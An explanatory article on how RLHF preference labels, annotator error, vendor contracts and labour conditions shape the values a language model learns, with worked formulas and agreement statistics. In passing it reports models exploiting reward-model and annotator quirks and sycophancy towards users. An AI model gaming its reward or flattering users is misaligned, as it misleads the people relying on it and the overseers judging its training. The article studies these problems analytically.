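# How vendor contracts and annotation pipelines shape the values learned from human feedback

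## How does an annotator's choice become part of a model's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards the answers that people choose when they compare several. AI labs apply it after pre-training, a much longer stage in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Pre-training gives a model grammar, facts and some skill at most kinds of writing, but it doesn't settle how the model should treat the person asking, such as how much to warn, when to decline and how long an answer should be. These questions often have no correct answer to check against, so labs pay people to compare answers and train the model on their choices.

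The people who judge a model's answers are called annotators, raters, labelers or AI trainers. Most of them work for a vendor, a company such as Scale AI or Appen that recruits and manages annotators and sells their work to labs. A preference label records an annotator's judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Researchers first used preference labels to train systems on simulated robot tasks and Atari games, then on text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to general instructions at OpenAI, with about 40 contractors. Annotators preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

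### From prompt to label

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is three sentences long, warns that the two drugs can interact, and refers the user to a pharmacist. Answer B is a page about both drugs, with the same warning near the end.

The lab supplies the prompt and the answers. For InstructGPT, most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the annotators wrote the rest. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal details. The answers usually come from the model in training or a closely related model. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, explains that models differ in how they write, so a model learns more from comparisons between its own answers than from comparisons taken from elsewhere.

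By this point the lab and the vendor have signed a contract and agreed on instructions for the task. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. The vendor, or a subcontractor it hires, then recruits the annotators. OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and picked those who did well on a screening test of their ability to spot harmful output and their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups.

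Annotators compare answers in a format that varies by project. A common one is a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so annotators had to favour one answer. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Labs generally reduce these ratings and rankings to a single bit per pair, A over B or B over A. The record is therefore the same whether an annotator found A slightly clearer or thought B was dangerous.

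The record also doesn't show that A was a good answer. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. The annotator also doesn't know the person who wrote the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotator could infer something different from what the user meant.

A reviewer may then check the label. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reviewer as a manager, an inspector or a senior annotator who goes through a portion of each person's work. The vendor delivers the approved labels in batches. Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about half a million dollars and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The lab should expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches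 a final model. If the ibuprofen label is kept, the lab pools it with other annotators' work and often with model-generated data. Liu and colleagues note that nobody can then reliably judge one annotator's work from how the finished model performs.

### From label to score

The lab next trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The standard link between these numbers and the labels is a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

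$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the chance that an annotator picks A over B. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even split, and the further A's score lies above B's, the more likely an annotator is to choose A. The gap between the scores equals the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance to B's. If 80% of annotators pick A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is 1.39.

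The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change none of them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, and they chose it so that the answers written by their annotators scored zero on average.

During training, the reward model's loss on each label is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded choice. If the model gives A an 80% chance, its loss is 0.22 when the label favours A and 1.61 when it favours B. Over many labels, the average loss is lowest when the probability the model gives to A matches the share of labels that favour A. The model therefore learns how often annotators choose one kind of answer over another, and their reasons affect it only through the pattern of their choices.

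Labs rarely have many labels for one pair of answers. Liu and colleagues treat each pair as having a single label, drawn at random from the opinions of a population. The reward model therefore has to pool evidence across similar pairs. It may learn that the answer with an early warning tends to win on medical questions, and then use that pattern to score answers to prompts no annotator saw. The method depends on this pooling, which can also turn a habit of the workforce into a general rule.

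To test how well reward models predict the choices of new annotators, OpenAI split its annotators into five groups, trained models on the labels from four and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose labels they had been trained on. The small gap suggests that the models' scores mostly reflected preferences the annotators shared. But all five groups were recruited through the same process, so the test doesn't show how well the scores would match other people's preferences.

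Another objection concerns the single number itself. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, Lambert says this number has to capture helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface on the screen. Economists can represent a person's preferences on one scale if those preferences meet certain conditions, such as consistency across choices (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Training still produces a score, but the score is a best fit to choices that may follow no single ordering.

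### From score to behaviour

In the last step, the chat model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators take no part in this step. The reward model's scores replace their judgments, and the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used here had no human labels.

A model that chases the score without limit will find answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the model's earlier behaviour. Leaving aside a term that some versions added to protect general language skills, the quantity to maximise is the average of

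$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chat model gives answer $y$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability before this stage began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 1$, a model that began with no leaning between A and B would end up favouring A by 4 to 1, the same split as among the annotators. With $\beta = 0.5$ it would favour A by 16 to 1. Actual training stops short of the exact solution, but the direction holds: a weak penalty turns a majority among annotators into something close to a fixed habit of the model.

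Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the labelled pairs, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It uses the same labels, so the model also learns from the mistakes in them.

A model trained this way may put the warning first whenever someone asks about combining drugs, including drugs that appear nowhere in the labels. Here, "learned values" means consistent priorities visible in a trained model's answers, such as caution over completeness or helpfulness over caution. The term implies nothing about inner states. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly their annotators and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

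Labels are only one source of these priorities, which also come from pre-training text and from the example answers that annotators write for the model to imitate. Lambert adds that outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model reflects the instructions its annotators received, because labs keep most of the data private.

### Human labels and AI feedback

Labs now combine human labels with AI feedback, which means preference labels or scores that a model produces. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic describes hiring workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In a separate training notice, it describes human reviewers who judge several responses to a prompt, alongside Constitutional AI, its method of training a model to follow written principles. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency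 Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on openness, Google described "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" for Gemini 2.5 Pro but declined, citing security, to name its main sources of human-made data.

None of these accounts gives proportions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the EU market, lists both preference data and synthetic data for Claude Opus 5 but gives no share for either. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) does the same for the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI reports using information from human trainers and, according to a help page, "increasingly" synthetic data. Even a published share of synthetic data would not show how many preference labels came from models, because the term covers all model-generated material. According to the 2026 text of Lambert's textbook,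 the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

Open recipes are more informative. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which documents a model in NVIDIA's Nemotron line, lists three data sources for the RLHF stage: HelpSteer3, a set of human preference labels; a selection of votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare chat models; and a blend of synthetic safety data. A large language model, which the developers trained with the HelpSteer3 method, scores answers by comparing them in pairs. Annotators' habits can pass into the final model through such a judge, so using a model instead of people to score answers does not remove the annotators' influence.

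### Random error and shared error

Standard reward-model training takes each label as an honest draw from what people prefer. Liu and colleagues replace this with a less flattering picture, in which an annotator judges with care a share $\eta$ of the time and otherwise flips a coin. If a share $p$ of people would prefer A on a careful reading, A's share of the labels is

$$q = \eta p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \eta)$$

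Suppose 80% of people prefer the short ibuprofen answer, A, and a fraction $\eta$ = 0.7 of labels come from careful judgements, while the rest are coin flips. Careful judgements for A make up 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of all labels, and coin flips for A add 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%, so A receives 71% of the labels. The log-odds in favour of A fall from 1.39 to 0.90. The reward model will therefore understate A's lead, but it will still rank A first.

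This holds for any $\eta$ above zero. The formula rearranges to $q - \tfrac{1}{2} = \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$, so coin flips shrink a majority towards half but never reverse it. Mistakes of this kind, which favour both sides equally, are random error, and a lab can largely overcome them by buying more labels. At $\eta = 0.7$ it needs roughly twice as many labels to detect a given majority with the same confidence.

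Suppose the careless annotators save effort by always picking the longer answer, B, instead of flipping a coin. A then receives votes only from careful annotators, so its share of the labels is $q = \eta p$. If 60% of people prefer A, that share is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and the reward model learns that B is better. This is called shared error, because many annotators make the same mistake. Training cannot distinguish it from a preference.

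| People who prefer A | What careless annotators do (30% of labels) | A's share of labels | Log-odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | nobody is careless | 80% | 1.39 |
| 80% | flip a coin | 71% | 0.90 |
| 80% | pick the longer answer, B | 56% | 0.24 |
| 60% | nobody is careless | 60% | 0.41 |
| 60% | flip a coin | 57% | 0.28 |
| 60% | pick the longer answer, B | 42% | −0.32 |

With these numbers, the shortcut overturns any majority for A smaller than about 71%, so only strong preferences survive. If anything, buying more labels makes the problem worse, because the lab becomes more certain of the wrong ranking.

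Random error can also do harm. Liu and colleagues assume for simplicity that $\eta$ is the same for every comparison. But annotators seem more likely to be careless when a comparison is hard, such as when they would have to look up a drug interaction, than when a glance is enough, as with tone. The better response in each pair would then still score higher, but the score gaps for accuracy would shrink while the gaps for tone stayed wide. A chat model trained on those scores could sacrifice accuracy for tone in a way that no careful annotator would endorse.

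Calling a choice an error also requires a standard, which here is what the same annotators would choose if they took care. If they read both answers closely and still like the longer one, that is a preference, but the label looks the same as one made carelessly. A lab that decides a pattern is unwanted can correct for it afterwards. For example, the *Nemotron-Cascade 2* recipe adjusts its scores for length and adds a bonus for concise answers of good quality, mainly to limit how much text the model generates. But length is easy to count. Lambert's textbook contrasts it with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user, which reflects human tendencies that few labs would think to cover in their instructions.

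If annotators share an error, having them evaluate the model trained on their labels will not expose it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls this practice "perilous" because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how annotators label, and a good result shows only that the model fits their choices. OpenAI still used its own annotators' preferences as the main measure for InstructGPT. It also ran public benchmarks for truthfulness and toxicity and brought in a second group of annotators who had produced no training data. That group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, but it came from the same vendors, so neither group would have noticed a habit common to those vendors' workers.

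## What do contracts between AI labs and data vendors fix?

A contract for preference labels sets how much data a vendor will deliver, by when, at what price, and on what grounds the lab may refuse it. Labs and vendors rarely publish these contracts, so most of what outsiders know comes from journalists, buyers who have described the process, a few standard templates, and remarks in technical papers.

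Lambert's description of a half-million-dollar, six-week purchase is the fullest public account from the buyer's side. He commissioned human data on a team at the AI company Hugging Face. He says vendors have more demand than they can meet. They favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and they often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Customers who want work in mathematics or coding have to book it weeks ahead.

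### A fixed delivery window

The lab and the vendor spend most of the contract's first weeks on calibration. The vendor delivers a batch, the lab finds problems in it, and the two sides narrow down what they want. By week four or five, the lab hopes to see the data improving its model.

Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) explains why labs want labels in instalments. Meta collected comparisons weekly and used them to train better reward models, and then better chat models. But a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar kinds of answers, so Meta gathered new comparisons of the latest chat model's answers before each round of training. It collected about 1.4 million comparisons in total. Lambert counts 14 stages of collection, an average of roughly 100,000 comparisons each.

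Because the contract sets a delivery window, annotators label outputs from whatever model the lab has ready at the time. A lab that falls behind can't easily postpone, because the vendor schedules its workforce weeks or months ahead. Lambert describes first-time buyers who reach the final weeks still collecting comparisons from models they have little confidence in. Even careful annotators can produce labels of little value from those models' outputs.

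The schedule also affects whose interpretation of the instructions the final labels reflect. Labs discard more of the early batches, so the remaining labels come disproportionately from annotators the lab has already corrected. This probably makes the labels more consistent, but it also moves them towards the views of the few researchers who write the corrections. No lab has reported how large that shift is.

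### What counts as acceptable work

Anysphere's *Inbound Master Services Agreement* is a rare public example of an AI company's standard vendor terms. Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor, wrote it for vendors of every kind, so it doesn't mention annotation. A separate statement of work, which Anysphere doesn't publish, sets the deliverables, schedule and fees for each project and overrides the general terms where the two conflict.

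Under the general terms, Anysphere has 30 days to accept or reject a delivery. If it rejects the work, it must explain why in writing and can then demand a free correction or refuse to pay. It may inspect unfinished work at any time. It may also end a project on 15 days' notice, paying for the work done up to then.

The lab accepts a delivery if it conforms to the statement of work, so the vendor is paid for meeting a written specification, whether or not the data later improves a model. That is fair to the vendor, which has no control over training. But it gives the vendor most reason to care about what the lab can check, such as the number of finished items or how often the labels match the lab's own. A finished label doesn't show whether the annotator did the research behind it, such as looking up a drug interaction.

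An obvious acceptance standard is agreement with the lab's own labels, but it can reward annotators for picking the longer answer without judging the pair. Suppose the lab's staff label 1,000 pairs and prefer the longer answer in 600 of them. Annotators judge 70% of the pairs carefully and, for simplicity, always match the staff on those. They rush the other 30%, in which the staff also prefer the longer answer 60% of the time. If they flip a coin on the rushed pairs, they match the staff on half of them, and the batch scores 85%. If they always pick the longer answer, they match on 60%, and the batch scores 88%.

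A lab that requires 87% would therefore reject the batch with random error and accept the batch with shared error, which does more damage in training. To catch the problem, the lab would have to check which answers the mistakes favour. In the second batch, all 120 mistakes favour the longer answer.

If a six-week project with weekly deliveries used Anysphere's 30-day limit, four more batches could arrive before the lab had to accept or reject the first. The lab would probably comment much sooner, and Anysphere's terms provide for regular check-ins. But a mistake the lab didn't catch early could affect most of the project.

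Vendors pass acceptance terms on to annotators. Under the *Annotator Master Services Agreement* of Claru AI, a small vendor, each project an annotator accepts becomes a separate statement of work with quality standards, acceptance criteria and a timeline. The annotator agrees to the version on the vendor's platform when they accept the project. A lab would need to see that version, as well as its own contract, to know what its annotators were asked to do.

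A written contract doesn't guarantee that the vendor will deliver. Lambert describes vendors repeatedly failing to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. He gives no figures, and vendors may remember these disputes differently.

### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

The best-documented contracts between an AI lab and a labelling company are three from late 2021 between OpenAI and Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME, that they were worth about $200,000 in total. Sama labelled passages that described sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for harmful text. These weren't preference labels, but the contracts show how a lab and a vendor can divide responsibility for the work.

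OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, so the full $200,000 would have bought 16,000 hours. An hourly price doesn't fix how many labels annotators should produce each hour. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read and label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. At $112.50 a shift, each label cost OpenAI about $1.61 by Sama's count, or as little as 45 cents by the employees' count. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. If so, Sama decided how long an annotator could spend on each passage, and OpenAI may not have known.

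The contract also put a company between the annotators and the people who could answer their questions. In March 2022, one Sama employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether an ambiguous story counted as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply. An annotator who gets no answer still has to choose a label. If a team leader then settles the question, the whole team may adopt an interpretation that the lab never intended.

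Sama delivered its last batch that same month, eight months early. It said it stopped because OpenAI had added instructions to a separate image project after work began, and some of them covered illegal material. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted that material. Four employees said managers had instead told them the reason was TIME's reporting on Sama's moderation work for Facebook. OpenAI said the contracts were ultimately worth about $150,000. Sama moved most of the roughly three dozen annotators to other work and some lost their jobs, so the team that had learned OpenAI's categories broke up. In January 2023 Sama announced that it was leaving all text and content-moderation work.

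### Vendors, subcontractors and experts

In 2026 a lab can choose among several kinds of vendor. Scale AI and Surge AI built their businesses on large pools of annotators. Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring platform and moved into training data after AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Outsourcing companies such as GlobalLogic and Telus supply annotators alongside other services.

Labs sometimes change vendors for reasons unrelated to the labels. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* (Buteau) cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave Scale after Meta invested in it, because rival labs feared their plans would leak. *Scale AI versus Mercor* (Combs, 2025) reported that Scale had sued Mercor and a former employee for allegedly stealing trade secrets. When a lab moves its work for reasons like these, it also changes the people whose preferences its model learns.

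The change may be smaller than it looks, because annotators often work for several vendors. *The Newest Gig Economy* (The Lowdown Blog, 2026) describes Sara Kubik, a lawyer who had worked for Mercor and two other AI-training companies. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter whose essay Longreads featured, worked on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. A lab that buys from two vendors to get independent judgements may get them from some of the same people through both.

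Subcontracting adds companies between the lab and the annotators. Anysphere lets its vendors subcontract if they remain responsible for the work and hold the subcontractor to terms at least as strict as their own. Anysphere can ask for a list of subcontractors that may handle its data, and can object to new ones. These rights help protect confidential information, but they cover only which companies are involved. A lab would have to ask separately how each company screens its annotators or rewords the guidelines for them.

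Vendors have also moved towards recruiting professional experts. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) described Mercor, Surge, Scale and Turing recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. According to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Mercor advertised contract work at $20 to $185 an hour, and Surge offered up to $1,000 an hour for startup chief executives and venture capital partners. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, lists Mercor's services as including RLHF, writing example answers, testing models and developing rubrics.

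Expert annotators should reduce factual errors. A pharmacist is more likely than a general annotator to notice that an answer misstates a drug interaction. But a pharmacist has no special authority on how long the answer should be or how strongly it should warn, and may bring professional habits to both questions. If most annotators on medical prompts are clinicians, the reward model could learn a clinician's caution as if it were everyone's preference. This is plausible, but no vendor has published data that would test it.

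### Secrecy about the client and the purpose

Confidentiality clauses bind both the lab and the vendor. Anysphere's agreement makes its own terms confidential and bars either side from making public statements about it without the other's approval. Lambert says vendors' default terms often forbid buyers from releasing the data. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have published all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it. Labs usually don't publish their instructions for annotators either. OpenAI released its InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

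Annotators often don't know which lab they are working for. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 data workers for The Verge and New York Magazine in 2026, found that vendors give projects codenames and refer to the customer only as "the client". Workers who find out the client's name are not allowed to tell anyone, even colleagues on the same project. One Mercor agreement let workers describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise in a field to improve models for a leading AI lab.

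Labs have good reason for these rules, since guidelines show competitors where a model is weak. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale left project documents open to the public, including at least seven confidential manuals for Google. The manuals described problems with Google's chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and included instructions for contractors on handling them. Some of the files still carried Google's branding, despite the attempt to hide the client's identity.

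Keeping the client's name secret may remove a bias, because annotators who don't know the client can't favour answers in that company's familiar style. But they also may not know whether the answers are meant for children, doctors or the general public, which affects how much warning an answer about ibuprofen should include. The guidelines could specify the audience without naming the client. If they don't, each annotator has to imagine a reader, and annotators with similar backgrounds may imagine similar ones. Nobody has published an experiment in which annotators judged the same answers with and without knowing the client or the purpose.

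Confidentiality also makes mistakes harder to find. Annotators who can't discuss a project outside official channels depend on the vendor's managers to explain unclear rules. If a manager misreads a rule, the whole team may repeat the error, and the lab's own checks may be the only way to catch it.

### How a changing contract reached Mercor's workers

*The invisible labor of AI*, the Online Journalism Awards entry for Dzieza's stories, describes Mercor as a supplier of data and workers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

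One of them, whom Dzieza calls Katya, reached Mercor's site through a job advertisement from a company called Crossing Hurdles. An AI system interviewed her. After a few weeks she signed a contract, agreed to install monitoring software and joined hundreds of people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Two days later Mercor paused the project, and soon afterwards cancelled it. Her next offer, to evaluate chatbot conversations, arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with training due to start 45 minutes after she signed.

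People across the industry explained the pattern to Dzieza. A lab finds, for example, that its model is weak in chemistry and asks a vendor for chemists. The chemists produce a batch of data, then work stops while the lab tests how the data affects the model. The lab may then ask for something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's original estimate no longer covers the work, so the vendor cuts pay or presses people to go faster.

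An invented example shows how strong that pressure can be. Suppose a vendor charges a lab $50 per task, expects each task to take an hour, and pays annotators $35 an hour, which leaves $15 per task for other costs and profit. If revised instructions stretch the task to an hour and a half, the vendor pays the annotator $52.50 and loses money on every task. To keep $15 at the same price, it has to cut pay to about $23 an hour or get annotators to finish in an hour again. Under an hourly contract like Sama's, the lab would pay for the extra time instead. Whether a lab pays by the task or by the hour therefore affects whether more careful instructions lead to more careful work.

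Terms can change abruptly, as they did on a project for Meta. Around 5,000 people were tagging the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour and had heard that the work would last until the end of 2025. In early November, Mercor ended the project, citing "scope changes". It then invited the workers to a new project, Nova, which paid $16 an hour for what they described to Dzieza as the same job. One worker told Business Insider that colleagues had wanted to boycott Nova but couldn't afford to.

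Mercor responded that its work is project-based and can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. In reply to Fowler's essay in Longreads, the company said it tries to give "as much notice as possible". A senior employee at another large data company told Dzieza that labs often give vendors little warning, partly because they don't yet know what data they need.

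The most likely effect on the labels is a loss of continuity. Annotators take time to calibrate, and when a team breaks up between batches, the project loses their understanding of the guidelines. If new annotators label the next batch under new instructions, the lab could struggle to tell whether a change in the labels came from the people or the instructions. Dzieza's reporting makes this plausible, but his sources described their working conditions, mostly on writing or tagging projects, and nobody compared the quality of labels before and after a pause or a pay cut.

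### Evidence that the choice of vendor matters

Meta's *Llama 2* paper reports that different annotation platforms and vendors "can result in markedly different downstream model performance". Meta got better results when it set aside millions of examples from other sources and used a smaller set produced by its own vendors. It stopped after collecting 27,540 of these vendor examples.

The remark appears in the paper's discussion of example answers that annotators wrote for the model to imitate, though readers often take it as evidence about preference labels. Meta didn't name the vendors, say how many it compared, give scores or explain what it meant by performance, which could be accuracy, writing quality or safety. A model trained on one vendor's data might have answered more questions correctly without being any more or less cautious.

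It is also unclear why one vendor's data worked better than another's. In the examples Meta published, annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer, so one vendor's annotators could have chosen more varied topics, written better or followed the guidelines more closely. Meta's annotators also wrote the prompts for the comparisons before choosing between answers, so a lab that compared vendors on preference labels collected this way would face the same difficulty.

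A better test would keep everything fixed except the source of the labels. *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024) did this for a narrower task. It collected labels for the same inputs from experts, two commercial vendors and several language models, trained identical models on each set of labels, and compared them on a held-out test set. A lab could do the same with preference labels by giving two vendors the same pairs of answers and the same guidelines, and comparing how the resulting chat models treat warnings, refusals and length. It would need to repeat this with several groups of annotators from each vendor, or it might mistake a difference between two groups for a difference between two vendors. No lab has published such a comparison.

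### Quality claims and unpublished terms

Vendors say quality is central to their business. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said Scale had lost its focus on quality, and that Mercor paid an average of $95 an hour, compared with roughly $30 at Scale and Surge. In a reply reproduced in Briefly's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO*, Scale said its data quality metrics were "at record highs". Foody's figures measure pay rather than quality, and Scale didn't name a metric in its reply. Still, vendors have an incentive to deliver good work, because a lab that can leave at short notice can take its next contract elsewhere.

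Formal promises are harder to find. In May 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, recorded a clause in Scale's public terms of service under which Scale does not guarantee accuracy. Software and service companies often include such disclaimers, and a large lab may well negotiate something stricter. Anthropic says the platforms it uses have agreed by contract to its standards for worker wellness, but according to ConductAtlas, the system card that mentions these standards doesn't explain what they require.

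No major AI lab appears to have published a complete statement of work for preference labels. The public record therefore lacks the terms that would affect the labels most directly:

- the agreement rate or other score that a batch must reach, and how many labels the lab checks
- the number of labels the vendor must deliver, and whether the lab pays by the label or by the hour
- who bears the cost when the lab changes the guidelines partway through
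- how many of the same annotators must stay from one batch to the next
- what the lab may learn about the annotators' backgrounds and about any subcontractor's screening

Another missing term is whether the vendor delivers every vote or only the majority's choice when several annotators judge the same pair. A lab that receives only the majority's choice can't distinguish a pair that split annotators three to two from one on which all five agreed.

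## How often do annotators disagree, and how much of the disagreement is error?

In published studies, two people comparing the same pair of chatbot answers choose the same one roughly 60% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Labs often settle disagreements by majority vote, or collect only one person's judgment per comparison, which leaves disagreement unmeasured. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most of InstructGPT's comparisons. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, but annotators also read prompts differently, want different things from a chatbot, or have no firm view.

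### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators check 100 answers for dangerous advice. Each flags ten, including five that they both flag. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither flagged, so their agreement rate is 90%. But two people who each flagged ten answers at random would agree on about 82%.

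Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance can be large. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but their kappa was zero.

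*Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends reporting both numbers for this reason. It also gives a common scale for reading kappa, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect.

If the two answers in a preference comparison appear in random order and annotators can't choose a tie, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50%. An agreement rate of 73% then corresponds to a kappa of 0.46, and 63% to 0.26. Errors that annotators share don't lower either measure. Two annotators who always pick the longer answer would agree on every pair and have a perfect kappa.

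### Published agreement rates

OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, agreed on 77.3%, even though they hadn't taken OpenAI's screening test. Research training doesn't seem to remove disagreement, since researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

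Anthropic reported a lower figure, about 63%, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), but this was the rate of agreement between crowdworkers and its own researchers. Anthropic had selected the crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model, while OpenAI had selected its contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. The gap between the two companies' figures may therefore be due as much to hiring as to the difficulty of the work.

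Agreement also varies by task. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, it ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. The 16 annotators had passed a test on easy pairs, and they gave four judgements per pair. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared one annotator's choice with the majority of three others in *Peering Through Preferences* and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie.

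Several newer datasets report a weighted kappa, which penalizes a clash between "A is much better" and "B is much better" far more than a clash between two slight preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for NVIDIA's set of over 40,000 comparisons. NVIDIA calculated this after keeping the three most similar labels for each pair and dropping pairs where even those three clashed, so the annotators agreed less than this figure suggests. For an earlier NVIDIA set, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports 0.465 for helpfulness scores before filtering and 0.706 afterwards. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reexamined the unfiltered HelpSteer2 labels and the labels from MultiPref, a collection of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each.

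| Source | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | annotators who produced training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | annotators who produced none, with each other | 77.3% |
| Anthropic (2022) | crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
| Bansal and colleagues | one annotator with the majority of three others | 62.7% |
| *HREF* | each annotator with the others, by type of task | 59.5% to 74.3% |
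| Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref annotators, before filtering | weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2 annotators, before filtering | weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer3-Preference annotators, after filtering | weighted kappa 0.890 |

These rates don't show how much of the disagreement is error. For example, if all annotators share the same preferences but each picks the wrong answer 16% of the time, two of them will agree on 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of pairs. The rate is also 73% if nobody makes a mistake but, on every pair, 16% of people sincerely prefer the less popular answer. It is 73% again if everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and splits evenly on the rest. Buying more labels for each pair would identify the third case, but it wouldn't distinguish the first two.

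### Four causes of disagreement

Two annotators could disagree about the ibuprofen answers for any of these reasons:

- One of them skims the long answer and misses the warning near the end.
- The prompt doesn't name the blood-pressure tablet or say who is asking, so one annotator pictures a worried patient and the other a nurse.
- One thinks a chatbot should put safety first, and the other thinks adults should get all the information.
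- One has no real view on three sentences versus a page, and might choose differently tomorrow.

Annotators can disagree because of carelessness, ambiguous prompts or different values. Only carelessness is clearly error, and better checking can reduce it. A fuller prompt can remove ambiguity, but checking won't resolve a difference in values.

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of answers as diverging when annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

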